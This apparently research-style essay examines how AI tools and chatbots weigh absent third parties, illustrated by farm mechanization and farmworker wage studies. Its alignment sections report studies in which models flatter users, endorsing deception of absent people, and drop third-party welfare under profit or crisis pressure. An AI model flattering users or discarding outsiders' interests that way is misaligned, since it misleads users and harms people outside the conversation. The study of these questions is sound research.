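Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, a longer version of the paper in which Overdorf and colleagues discussed Waze, modelled what happens when a provider leaves people out. The provider chooses its system's settings, θ. These might determine how readily the valley's tool recommends a machine. U(θ) is the provider's own utility, such as its revenue. B̂(θ) is its estimate of the benefit to society, which it gets by adding up the benefits to individuals:

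B̂(θ) = Σ B̂ᵢ(θ).

In practice it can include only the people it knows about. The true benefit, B(θ), includes everyone affected. The provider considers the settings at which it could not raise either U or B̂ without lowering the other, and picks the one with the highest B̂. This is a remarkably public-spirited company, since it puts its estimate of social benefit ahead of its revenue. If it picks θ*, but would have picked θ° had it known the true benefit, the externality is

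ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°).

At its present settings, the valley's tool has a true benefit of $150,000 a year. The vendor meant well but left most of the valley out of its estimate, which is $1,000,000. Suppose that more cautious settings would earn the farms $700,000 and cost everyone else $300,000. The vendor would reject them because they would lower its estimate by $300,000. But their true benefit is $400,000, so if they are the best available, ΔB is −$250,000.

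Kulynych and colleagues also estimate that ΔB grows roughly with the square of small errors in B̂. The true benefit is almost flat near the best settings, like the top of a smooth hill, so moving slightly away from them loses little benefit, but moving twice as far loses about four times as much. If settings that lead to five machines too many cost the valley $25,000, settings that lead to ten too many would cost about $100,000.

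To derive this, they suppose that the provider replaces a tiny fraction of its estimate with the truth, and calculate how fast the true benefit rises. The rate is approximately

−∇B(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇B(θ*),

where ∇B(θ*) is the slope of the true benefit at the provider's chosen settings, and H describes how sharply a weighted mixture of U and B̂ curves there. The slope appears twice, so the rate is at least proportional to its square. The derivation assumes that U, B and B̂ are all smooth and strictly concave, which means that each curves downwards everywhere and has at most one peak. It also assumes that θ* is close to the peak of B̂ and that the correction is very small.

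These assumptions fit the valley badly. Leaving out 400 pickers is a large error, and a farm either buys a machine or doesn't, so benefits and losses change in jumps rather than smoothly. The result is useful mainly as a warning that the harm from a bad estimate can grow faster than the error. The derivation also shows that omitting a loss distorts the choice of settings only if the loss varies between settings. If the neighbours lost $500 each under every setting, leaving them out would not change which setting the vendor chose, though it could still make the tool look worth offering when it wasn't.

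Kulynych and colleagues point out that a provider may have no incentive to act on better estimates, and that some systems have harmful goals. Face recognition software that works equally well on every skin color can still deprive the whole population of privacy.

### Fairness with spillovers

Some recent work on fairness includes spillovers, the effects of a technology on people who did not adopt it. *Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization* (2026) examines how to choose which members of a social network receive something first, and separates fair access at the start from a fair share of the benefits as they spread. *COPF* (2026) presents a fairness method for changing networks where treating one pair of members can affect nearby pairs for a limited time. Both methods count spillovers only among people already in the network.

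Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, come closer to the valley's problem because the things they make decisions about are different from the people affected. They studied which American coal-fired power plants should install scrubbers, which remove at least 90% of the sulfur dioxide from a plant's emissions. The health benefits go to people living downwind, sometimes far away. Kim and colleagues therefore used one set of records for plants and another for ZIP codes, with a map based on weather data to link them. They calculated each ZIP code's exposure as

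Āᵢ = (1/J) Σ Hᵢⱼ Aⱼ,

where J is the number of plants, Hᵢⱼ is how strongly pollution from plant j reaches ZIP code i, and Aⱼ is 1 if the plant has a scrubber and 0 if it doesn't. They combined this with the health records of 2.2 million people on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for Americans aged 65 and over.

The poorest quarter of ZIP codes generally benefited less from scrubbers than the rest. Plans that narrowed this gap prevented fewer deaths than plans that maximized the total benefit on the same budget. Assuming no plant already had a scrubber, Kim and colleagues found a fair and efficient plan at 12% of the cost of equipping every plant, but not at 10%. Starting from the scrubbers already in place in 2005, they needed 30%. The figures depend on a model in which health effects are proportional to exposure, and those for the fair plans have no estimates of statistical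 uncertainty.

A vendor could build a similar map for the valley, with a row for each picker and the share of her pay that comes from each farm. If she earned 60% of her pay at a farm that bought a machine, her exposure would be 0.6. But job losses spread differently from smoke, because displaced pickers look for work on other farms and may push down wages there. A picker whose own employers bought no machines could also earn less. Someone would also have to record what happened to the pickers' earnings. Even the power plant study leaves out most people under 65, who breathe the same air but have no Medicare records.

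### Responding from outside the system

Kulynych and colleagues propose "protective optimization technologies" for people whose interests a provider will not take into account. These tools help people outside a system act for themselves by changing its inputs so that it does them less harm.

Their main case is Leonia, a town in New Jersey near a bridge into New York City. Waze sent so many drivers through Leonia that the town briefly closed its streets to outside traffic. The closure turned out to be illegal, so Kulynych and colleagues looked for a legal alternative. They represented the town as a network of 251 junctions and 661 road segments. They then had a computer find the cheapest set of segments to slow down, for example with speed bumps or stop signs, so that no route through the town would be faster than the highway.

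Kulynych and colleagues estimated that Waze would normally start diverting drivers when highway traffic slowed to about 31 miles per hour. If the town could make selected streets take 25% longer to drive, diversions would not begin until highway traffic slowed to 26 miles per hour, and with increases of 75%, the threshold would fall to 19. In Lieusaint, a larger town in France, increases of 75% lowered the threshold from 16 to about 10 miles per hour. These results come from a model. Waze's routing method is secret, so the researchers had to assume that Waze picks the fastest route.

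The plan has obvious drawbacks. Residents' own journeys take longer, especially in Lieusaint, and the diverted traffic would probably go through some other town. If the highway came to a standstill, no number of speed bumps would keep drivers away. In a second case, a group of borrowers took out and repaid ten carefully chosen loans from a simulated bank. The bank's retrained software then wrongly refused nine fewer people in a disadvantaged group, but it also approved more people who would default. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that if several groups tried to influence a system at once, those with the most knowledge and resources would probably win.

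These methods also require that the people affected can change one of the tool's inputs. A town controls its streets, but the valley's pickers can influence the tool mainly through the farms' wage bills. If they win a raise, machines become relatively cheaper and the tool recommends machines to more farms, so the pickers would have to accept lower pay to get it to recommend fewer.

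## Whose interests alignment training takes in

The valley's tool learns from farm profits, so nobody has a chance to object on the pickers' behalf while it is learning. Chatbots, however, go through alignment training, which developers use to make a model behave as they intend. Part of this training uses people's judgements of the chatbot's answers, and any of those people could mark down an answer that would hurt someone outside the conversation.

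### How preference training works

Suppose a grower asks a chatbot how to cut the cost of the harvest. Answer A recommends buying a machine this year. Answer B recommends phasing in the same machine over three seasons, so the pickers have time to find other work. B costs the farm slightly more.

The usual form of preference training has three steps:

1. Raters compare pairs of answers and choose the better one.
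2. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to these choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and the scores should predict the raters' choices through the formula P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If raters choose A 80% of the time, A's score ends up about 1.39 higher than B's.
3. Developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high scores, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point.

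In the third step, developers look for the model π that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a request, y is the model's answer, and E is the average over many requests and answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and π₀ is the starting model. The number λ sets how heavily the model is penalized for moving away from π₀. Without this penalty, the chatbot could produce strange text that scores well only because the reward model wasn't trained on anything like it.

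Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, derives the exact solution to an equivalent problem. It implies that the odds between two answers after training are

π(A) / π(B) = [ π₀(A) / π₀(B) ] × e^((r_A − r_B)/λ).

If the starting model gave A and B equally often and λ is 0.5, the odds become 16 to 1. The chatbot gives A rather than B 94% of the time, although a fifth of the raters' choices were for B.

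If a tenth of the raters once picked fruit and always choose B, while the rest still choose A 80% of the time, A wins 72% of the comparisons, and the trained chatbot still gives A 87% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, and some developers skip the separate reward model, but training generally tends to amplify the majority's choice whenever λ is below 1.

### How an outsider's loss gets into the score

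The objective has no term for the picker's loss, so that loss can influence training only through r. Suppose two answers are equally useful to the grower, and the raters don't notice that one would harm the pickers more. The answers then get equal scores, and training leaves their relative odds as they were in the starting model. Any consideration for farm workers that the model picked up from its training text survives, but this comparison doesn't strengthen it. If the more harmful answer also saves the grower money, training makes it more common, because the raters notice only the saving.

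A rater can easily notice some harms by reading the answer, such as instructions for poisoning a well. But if wages fall after 100 farms each take similar advice, the rater can't see that in any one conversation, and doesn't find out what happens the next season.

Raters also follow instructions. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported using about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data. The team reversed this priority for its final evaluations, but the comparisons that trained the model favored the user.

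Users' own ratings probably favor the user even more. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels in which the other person was absent from the conversation. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who talked to a flattering chatbot became less willing to repair the quarrel but rated its answers as better. Training on such ratings would teach a model to take the user's side.

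A reward model can also generalize to answers that no rater has seen. If raters mark down advice to dump pesticide in a river, the model may give low scores to other advice that would harm neighbours. It is hard to predict whether the model would do the same for advice to cut wages, since raters may see a wage cut as an ordinary part of business.

Developers can avoid relying on what raters notice by writing principles down. In a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares two answers against a written principle, and its choices, rather than a person's, train the reward model. Anthropic now lists its principles for its model Claude in a long document it calls a constitution. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses this document directly in training, including to rank responses and to produce synthetic data, meaning training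 examples that a model has written. A sentence about workers in the constitution could therefore change the scores of many answers even if no rater had thought about pickers.

### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, "operators" who build products on Claude, and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though users have some protections that an operator cannot remove.

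Askell and colleagues distinguish principals, who have the authority to instruct Claude, from "those whose interests Claude should give weight to", who include third parties. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side "but without representing their interests in the negotiation".

The examples in that passage are people who take part in the conversation, such as the other party to a negotiation or someone whose words Claude is translating. The part of the document on avoiding harm covers more people. Askell and colleagues list physical, psychological, financial and societal harms to "third parties, non-human beings, society, or the world". A picker's lost pay is a financial harm to a third party, so the list covers it. But the list does not mention lost wages or unemployment, or distinguish between losing money to a fraud and losing it to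 a competitor.

How seriously Claude should take a harm depends partly on its probability, its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether Claude causes it directly. Several of these count against the picker, because the grower decides whether to buy the machine, a salesman could have given the same advice, and the picker may find other work. The number of pickers and their low incomes count in her favor. The economic value of the advice and a general presumption against refusing to help favor advising the grower. Askell and colleagues also don't want Claude to lecture users who haven't asked for ethical guidance. A model that followed all this would almost certainly help the grower choose a machine, and might or might not mention the pickers.

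In one passage, they do worry about AI replacing human labour. People trying to seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate, but AI could replace them. However, the concern is about losing this check on power, not about what happens to the soldiers' pay.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company updated it because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. These three fill the same roles as Anthropic's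 principals.

Two of the five values concern outsiders. Minimizing harm includes accounting for the "foreseeable consequences" of the model's actions, and care includes attending to "the circumstances of those affected". Lost work is a foreseeable consequence of advice to mechanize, and the picker is among those affected. But as Newsroom America reports them, neither value refers to jobs or wages or includes a way to weigh a picker's loss against a grower's gain. An earlier explanation, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, set the goal of preventing "serious harm to users or others". It is debatable whether losing $1,500 a year is serious harm, but it could well be for someone on a picker's income.

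The previous edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), divided risks into three categories. The first was misaligned goals, as when a user asks an assistant to clean up a desktop and it deletes all the files. The picker has a different problem, because she loses when the assistant understands the grower perfectly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two editions similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The grower's question is difficult because it is lawful and reasonable, and most of the harm comes from many other growers asking it too.

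No outside standard requires developers to be more specific. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance for writing model specs. Each company therefore decides for itself how much an outsider's wages matter.

### Tests of how models treat third parties

Park, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, tested how training affects a model's priorities. The main experiment used two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta with downloadable weights. One version had only learned to continue text, while the other had also been through instruction tuning and alignment training.

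Park gave each model eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs or where to move a facility. For each decision, the model ranked five groups by priority: shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability. The prompt included a request from each group. In the cost-cutting case, for example, employees asked the firm to avoid layoffs, and communities asked it to avoid local job losses. Park collected 400 rankings from each model, 50 per decision, and varied the order in which the groups appeared.

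| | Before alignment training | After alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Shareholders' average rank | 1.82 | 3.01 |
| Customers' average rank | 2.88 | 1.88 |

Training moved shareholders from first place to the middle and put customers at the top, but the ranking became only slightly more equal. When Park converted the ranks into weights, their total distance from an equal split fell from 0.316 to 0.300.

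The five average ranks always add up to 15, so any places shareholders lost went to the other groups. Shareholders fell by 1.19 places. Most of that went to customers, whom a firm already has a commercial reason to listen to. They rose by 1.00, which left a combined net gain of 0.19 for employees, communities and sustainability. Employees made a statistically significant gain, but communities, the closest of the five to absent parties, did not.

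The experiment has serious limits as a test of how models treat absent parties. Because every group's request was in the prompt, it could not show whether a model would have raised local job losses on its own. The decisions were deliberately generic, with no figures for what each group stood to gain or lose. The model was small and dates from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The comparison also measures the combined effect of everything Meta did after the first stage of training, including but not limited to preference training.

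Park's other experiment included commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It used 20 choices between an option that fitted developers' published aims, such as safety and honesty, and one that put profit or efficiency first. In a food-safety case, a factory could stop production to find a source of contamination or keep going while levels remained legal. Three of the 20 concerned the welfare of third parties.

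With no added pressure, both commercial models chose the first kind of option in all 50 samples of every scenario. Park then added a sentence about shareholders' returns, a financial crisis or competition, and counted how often a model's majority choice switched.

| | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama after alignment training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party welfare | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
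| Honesty and physical safety | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| All scenarios | 15 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 5 of 57 |

All three models switched most readily in scenarios about third-party welfare, the only kind in which Claude switched at all. Three scenarios are too few to establish a general rule, and switching isn't always wrong. The crisis prompt described a risk of bankruptcy within months, which would presumably hurt third parties too. Still, growers often have money worries and could easily mention them, so a model might fail to take pickers' welfare into account in the conversations where it matters.

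The Llama results are more encouraging. Before alignment training, the model did not favor the protective option in any of the three third-party scenarios, but afterwards it favored that option in all three. Training can therefore lead a model to take outsiders' interests into account, at least when the prompt mentions them.

Park also calculated how hard such a preference is to reverse. If a model chooses an option with probability p, its behavior must shift by a KL distance of at least −½ ln[4p(1 − p)] before it is equally likely to choose the other. The distance is 0.51 when p is 0.90 and 1.61 when p is 0.99. In the trained version of Llama, pressure reversed two of the four choices with a distance below 0.3 and none of the nine with a distance above 1. A developer that trained a strong enough preference for protecting outsiders could expect it to persist under most growers' prompts, while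 a weak preference would offer little protection. The developer chooses how strong to make the preference, and a farm that picks a chatbot usually accepts that choice without knowing it.

### What different theories owe the picker

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), reject two common definitions of an aligned model, as one that does what its user intends or as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both definitions offer too little guidance when several parties are involved, and give too little weight to the need to justify a system to the people it affects, who disagree about what is valuable. On their account, a model is aligned if it follows principles that came out of a fair process.

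The picker would then be owed a justification for the rules under which chatbots advise farms, but not a veto over each machine. One such rule might allow a chatbot to help any farm cut its labour costs lawfully. A picker who could count on finding other work might accept that rule in return for cheaper food, but one in a valley where prices don't fall and there are few other jobs has good reason to object. The account is attractive because it gives her a claim without making the chatbot her representative. However, the result depends on who takes part in the process and what they know, and pickers could easily be missing from that too.

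LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, borrows a framework that economists use for employers and employees, or shareholders and managers. A principal hands a task to an agent, who may have different goals or know things that the principal doesn't. LaCroix argues that an AI system can be misaligned along three axes:

- objectives, when the quantity the system maximizes is a poor stand-in for what people want from it;
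- information, when people cannot observe or check what the system is doing;
- principals, when the system serves some people's goals at the expense of others'.

Success on one axis doesn't guarantee success on another. The valley's tool could estimate farm profits perfectly and explain every recommendation, and still be misaligned on the third axis. Failure on one axis can also worsen failure on another. In predictive policing, for example, where software trained on past arrests suggests where to send officers, the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct it.

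LaCroix uses "principal" more broadly than Anthropic does, so that it can include people a system affects who give it no instructions, such as the picker. She is owed mainly an institutional way to contest how others set the tool's objective and judge its results. That doesn't settle her conflict with the grower, because if both are principals, somebody still has to decide whose goal gives way.

Some researchers had proposed building AI that follows the combined ethical views of society. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum replied that there is no single combined view, because the answer depends on three choices that designers must make first: whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers cannot leave these choices to the AI, since it would need some answer to them before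 it could begin.

Preference training involves all three choices. The raters are the people with standing. Developers measure their views by having them choose between two answers, then aggregate the choices by fitting one set of scores to all of them. In the fruit picker example, the former pickers had standing as raters, but the trained chatbot still gave Answer A 87% of the time. Hiring some farm workers as raters would therefore do little for pickers unless the developer also changed how it combined the ratings. Baum uses "standing" to mean having one's ethical views counted, which is narrower than having one's interests counted.

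Baum also pointed out that designers who don't use votes face similar questions. When Anthropic's staff wrote that Claude should weigh third parties' interests, they decided whom to count and left most of the weighing to the model.

A fourth approach treats an AI assistant as a fiduciary, someone such as a lawyer or trustee who has a legal duty of loyalty and care towards a particular person. Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman describe how to build one in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The designer first identifies the system's principals, the people to whom it owes this duty, then works out what is in their best interests. If the grower is the principal, the assistant owes the picker roughly what a lawyer owes the other side in a dispute. It must not lie to her or help the grower cheat her of wages she has earned, but it has no duty to protect her job. She would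 get full loyalty in her own conversations with a chatbot, but these would not influence the advice the grower gets.

### Loyalty to the user

Loyalty to the user has practical advantages. If a chatbot quietly favored pickers, a grower who asked it for advice could not tell whether a cautious estimate of a machine's profits was honest. The choice of machinery is also lawful and belongs to the farm. A chatbot that steered thousands of farms towards its developer's idea of a fair harvest would give that company a great deal of influence over agriculture that no farmer or picker had voted to give it.

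Defenders of loyalty can add that the law protects outsiders. Lawyers serve only their clients, and society tolerates this because judges, opposing lawyers and legislatures look after everyone else. On this view, if farms are replacing pickers too quickly, the remedy is a tax, a retraining program or unemployment insurance. Elected governments can compare the interests of farms, workers and shoppers across a whole region, which a chatbot talking to one grower cannot do.

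This division of labour fails if the law does not protect the other people affected. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". The comparison works well for the neighbours' groundwater if the state limits pumping. But building codes exist because governments wrote them, and generally no code limits how many pickers a farm may replace. A picker usually can't sue a farm just for buying a machine. The law has gaps even for more familiar kinds of damage. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps remain for AI agents, especially over the liability of model developers.

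The comparison with lawyers is also weaker than it looks, because the other side in a lawsuit knows about the case and can hire its own lawyer. The picker doesn't know that the grower is asking a chatbot about the harvest, and nobody in the conversation represents her. A human adviser might at least live in the valley and know some of the pickers.

The worry about hidden bias is a good reason for a chatbot to be open, but it doesn't require the chatbot to leave out the pickers. It could give the grower an honest estimate of the machine's profits, mention that about four pickers per farm depend on the work, and offer the three-season plan with its extra cost. The grower would still decide, so this would protect the pickers only as far as the grower's conscience allowed. It would probably help, though, where a short delay would cost little and nobody had thought of it.

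The vendor of the valley's tool has less excuse. It decides what the software maximizes on 100 farms, and it can foresee a loss to the pickers that no single grower would see. A farm's right to choose its own machinery doesn't entitle the vendor to ignore a $600,000 loss when it assesses the tool. The vendor could base every recommendation on the interests of the farm that paid for it and still estimate how those recommendations affect the pickers before deciding whether, and on what terms, to sell them.

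## Farm machines and the workers they displaced

To estimate its tool's effect on the pickers, the valley's vendor would need to know how far their pay falls when machines take over part of the harvest. Economists have studied several farm machines and found that the harm to workers ranged from serious to almost none. Much of the difference comes from the workers' outside option, the best other work or income available to someone who loses a job.

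### How a machine lowers pay

When a machine takes over a task, farms need fewer days of labor, and workers compete for the days that remain. If workers can easily find other jobs, some leave as soon as pay dips, so farms that still need people have to offer nearly the old rate. Workers who can't find other jobs stay and accept lower pay.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage by which people cut the work they offer when pay falls by 1%. If a crop needs a fixed number of workers per acre, so that lower pay doesn't lead farms to hire more, then roughly

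fall in pay (%) = fall in days of work (%) ÷ elasticity.

Suppose the valley's 400 pickers each work 100 days a year at $150 a day, earning $6 million in total, and machines eliminate 5% of those workdays.

| Elasticity | Fall in daily pay | Farm pay lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (many other jobs) | 1% | $357,000 |
| 1 | 5% | $585,000 |
| 0.5 (few other jobs) | 10% | $870,000 |

The lost days account for $300,000 in every row. The rest is a pay cut on days the pickers still work, and it benefits every farm that hires them, whether or not the farm has a machine. The top row also overstates the harm, because pickers who leave when pay falls by 1% must have had other work that paid almost as well.

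Machines can also increase demand for labour. If they make a crop cheaper to grow, farms may plant more of it and need more people for the tasks still done by hand. Farms also need people to drive and repair the machines. These jobs help a displaced picker only if she can get one.

### Drum seeders in Telangana

In Telangana, a state in southern India, women transplant rice seedlings by hand, crouching in flooded fields. *Labor Market Effects of Agricultural Mechanization* (Brownstone, 2025) reports an experiment with drum seeders. These are simple plastic devices that a farmer rolls across a damp field to drop seed in rows, which makes transplanting unnecessary. One seeder can sow up to four acres a day, while transplanting an acre takes about ten days of work.

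Working with the state government, Brownstone arranged for 205 randomly chosen villages to rent out seeders at 250 rupees (about $3) a day, with training from government farm advisers. Another 137 villages carried on as before. Surveys covered about 2,200 farmers and 1,400 women who did manual work. Only 2.5% of the women worked outside their own village in the main season, so each village was nearly a separate labour market. Comparing whole villages could therefore show how pay changed.

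| | Villages without the program | Effect of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Hired women's work per acre, in days | 9.63 | −0.72 (7%) |
| Pay per acre transplanted | 5,777 rupees | −336 rupees (6%) |
| Pay per day of transplanting | 557 rupees | −17 rupees (3%) |
| Profit per acre of rice | $216 | +$20 (9%) |
| Profit per acre, all crops | $247 | +$15 (6%) |

The paper's introduction reports an 8% gain in rice profits, which matches a version of the estimate that limits the influence of extreme values. The 6% gain for all crops is less certain because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

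These effects are large for a device that few farmers used. The share of farmers using a seeder rose from 1% to about 4%, and the extra area came to some 40 acres per village. Farmers who kept transplanting also spent 7% less on hired labour, but that comparison is not clean, because the farmers who switched tended to have more land, which changed the mix of farms still transplanting. Brownstone still has a good argument that the spillover is real. Average spending on hired labour fell by 10%, and if only the few adopters had saved money, each would have had to save more than their entire labour bill.

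Pay fell mostly on the season's best-paid days. Farmers have a short window for moving seedlings into the field, and pay jumps when many of them need workers at once. In *When is agricultural mechanization most effective for development*, Brownstone explains that the program left the median wage unchanged but reduced these jumps. Together, 7% less work and 3% to 6% lower pay imply that women's earnings from transplanting fell by roughly 10% to 13%.

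Village leaders had not expected this. They knew that many of their constituents depended on transplanting wages, but they thought the seeders would do no harm because farmers kept complaining of a labour shortage. The farmers meant a shortage of workers at the wage they were used to paying. For the women, the transplanting weeks were the most valuable of the year.

### Whether the women found other work

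The phone survey found no sign that displaced women moved into other jobs in the short run. ATAI's *Leveraging Local Governments to Support Rice Mechanization in India*, a summary from the research initiative that helped fund the trial, reports that workers in the seeder villages wanted six more days of public employment than they could get, compared with four elsewhere. The regression in the trial's paper is weaker evidence than this suggests. The two-day difference is between the effect on regular transplanters and the effect on other women, who wanted about one day less than similar women in villages without the program. For the regular transplanters, the shortfall grew by only about 0.8 of a day, and the paper does not give a significance test for that figure.

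Women wanted public employment even though it paid half the median transplanting wage, which is stronger evidence that their alternatives were poor. The fall in pay also suggests this. If the women had had good alternatives, a 7% drop in work would have barely changed what farmers had to pay.

The losses fell mostly on people with little or no land. More than half of the women who work as farm labourers belong to households that own land, so a family could lose wages and gain profits at the same time. Brownstone estimates that the poorest fifth of households lost overall and that the largest landowners gained most. *Sowing change* (2025), from the International Food Policy Research Institute, likewise identifies landless labourers, especially women, as the clear losers when farmers sow rice directly instead of transplanting it. Women told the institute that they usually earned about 240 rupees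 a day for 30 to 40 days of transplanting, so a woman who lost all that work would lose 7,200 to 9,600 rupees a season.

The farms grew about the same amount of rice as before, so the wider benefit depends on what the women did with the time they no longer spent transplanting. Brownstone argues that if they were simply unemployed, the village as a whole became no more productive, even though farm profits rose. That reasoning leaves out the value of escaping the work, which exposes people to snakes, mosquitoes and water-borne disease. Earlier research found that wives in Indian farming households were willing to pay more than their husbands for a drum seeder. But those wives also shared in the savings, whereas a landless woman who is spared the work loses her wage.

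### Why lower pay slows mechanization

Brownstone also built a model of a village in which a seeder costs a farmer a fixed amount α, including the trouble of learning to use it. Transplanting takes ten days of work per acre at a daily wage w. A farm of L acres gains from switching only if

10 × w × L > α, or L > α / (10w).

The largest farms switch first. This lowers w, which raises the size a farm must be before a seeder pays, so the next-largest farms keep transplanting by hand. Brownstone simulated the same 8.6% cut in α under three conditions:

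| | Fall in pay | Farms using seeders (1.1% before) | Rise in output per worker, all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Telangana | 6.3% | 3.4% | 5% |
| Public employment takes half of those displaced | 5.5% | 4.4% | 2% |
| Women can move more easily to other jobs | 1.7% | 9.1% | 19% |

The introduction describes the third case as a less elastic supply of labour, but the calculations use a more elastic one, which is the only choice consistent with the smaller pay cut. By the same formula, about 11% of farms would have switched if pay had not fallen at all.

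The last column is the least reliable because it assumes that a displaced woman's next activity is worth the going wage and that public employment produces nothing. The result for adoption is more convincing and gives farmers a selfish reason to care about transplanters' prospects. Free buses for women, which Telangana recently introduced, could protect transplanters' pay and make seeders profitable on more farms.

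### Trials that compare neighbours

A trial that gave seeders to some farmers in a village and compared them with their neighbours would probably have missed the pay cut. Suppose a subsidy saves the farmers who receive it 500 rupees an acre, and also lowers village wages enough to save every farmer 300. The subsidized farmers save 800 and their neighbours save 300, so the trial would find a difference of 500, which leaves out the pay the workers lost.

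*Mechanizing Agriculture* (Caunedo and Kala, 2021) reports a trial with this limitation in the neighbouring state of Karnataka. The trial enrolled about 7,100 farmers in 190 villages and gave some of them vouchers to rent farm machinery. Some villages received no vouchers, but the main estimates compare farmers within the same village, so a change in the village wage would be the same for both groups and cancel out.

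The study still shows how much labour farms used. Farmers with vouchers used the machines to prepare their land, but the largest saving in hired labour came later in the season, when they employed women for about 4.2 fewer days per acre, from an average of 37. This is probably because thorough tillage leaves fewer weeds to pull. Counting only the labour saved in preparing the land would therefore have missed most of the displacement.

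Caunedo and Kala calculate that the vouchers improved welfare by the equivalent of 7.6% more consumption, two-thirds of it as leisure. The figure covers farming households as employers but not the women they stopped hiring. Caunedo and Kala found no evidence that labour costs changed, took wages as given, and left the effects of larger schemes to future research. That was reasonable for a small subsidy, but a government that used the 7.6% to justify a national program would leave out much of the harm.

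### Combine harvesters in Bangladesh

Between 2020 and 2023, Bangladesh's government ran a national program that helped farmers and contractors buy nearly 9,000 combine harvesters by paying 50% to 70% of the price. The share of farmers using machines to harvest the main rice crop rose from under 1% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. An earlier assessment found that labour costs were 38% to 70% lower in areas that received many harvesters. It counted this as a success, although part of any such saving is income that workers no longer receive.

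Mahzab, Bakhtiar and colleagues (2025), in *Labor Market and Gender Impacts of Agricultural Mechanization*, looked at what happened to those workers. They used national household surveys from 2010, 2016 and 2022, and a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in areas with many harvesters) − (change in areas with few).

The second term removes changes that affected the whole country, such as the pandemic, provided they affected both kinds of area equally. The two groups had followed similar trends between 2010 and 2016, which supports the comparison.

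| | Comparison level | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Men self-employed in farming | 25.1% | +5.3 |
| Men in farm wage work | 22.3% | −2.4 |
| Women in any employment | 8.6% | −1.8 |
| Households with a member working abroad | 8.5% | +6.1 |

Men moved from working for wages to working for themselves, perhaps partly in jobs connected with the machines. Women had done much of the threshing, sorting and packing, which a combine either does or makes unnecessary, and they did not move into work off the farm. A drop of 1.8 points from 8.6% means about a fifth of employed women lost their work, but the estimate is significant only at the 10% level, so chance could plausibly explain it. The paper also reports a 2.6-point fall in women's farm self-employment. That result is statistically stronger but hard to interpret, because the table gives a comparison level of 25.1% for such work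 but only 2.0% for women's farm work of any kind.

Pay fell in Telangana, but here farm workers' daily wages rose by about 9%, again significant only at the 10% level, while there was less wage work. Mahzab and colleagues suggest that machines freed people to take better jobs abroad. It is also possible that harvesters went to places people were already leaving, since the government was trying to relieve labour shortages. The surveys cannot show whether the machines arrived or the workers began leaving first.

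Women fared worse than men in India as well. In *Agricultural Mechanization and Gendered Structural Transformation in India*, Saha, Gulati and Bird found that after farmers adopted mechanized tilling, men moved to other work on or off the farm, while women's participation in the rural labour force fell. An average across all workers can therefore hide large job losses among women.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

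English farm labourers in the early nineteenth century depended on threshing, or beating grain from its husks, for up to half their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began smashing the machines, and the unrest spread across much of England under the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of that year, and the courts passed 252 death sentences.

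In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested how far threshing machines caused the riots. They used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had threshers. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, so the study also compared parishes with different soils. Early threshers were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots, although before 1830 they had about as much unrest as the others.

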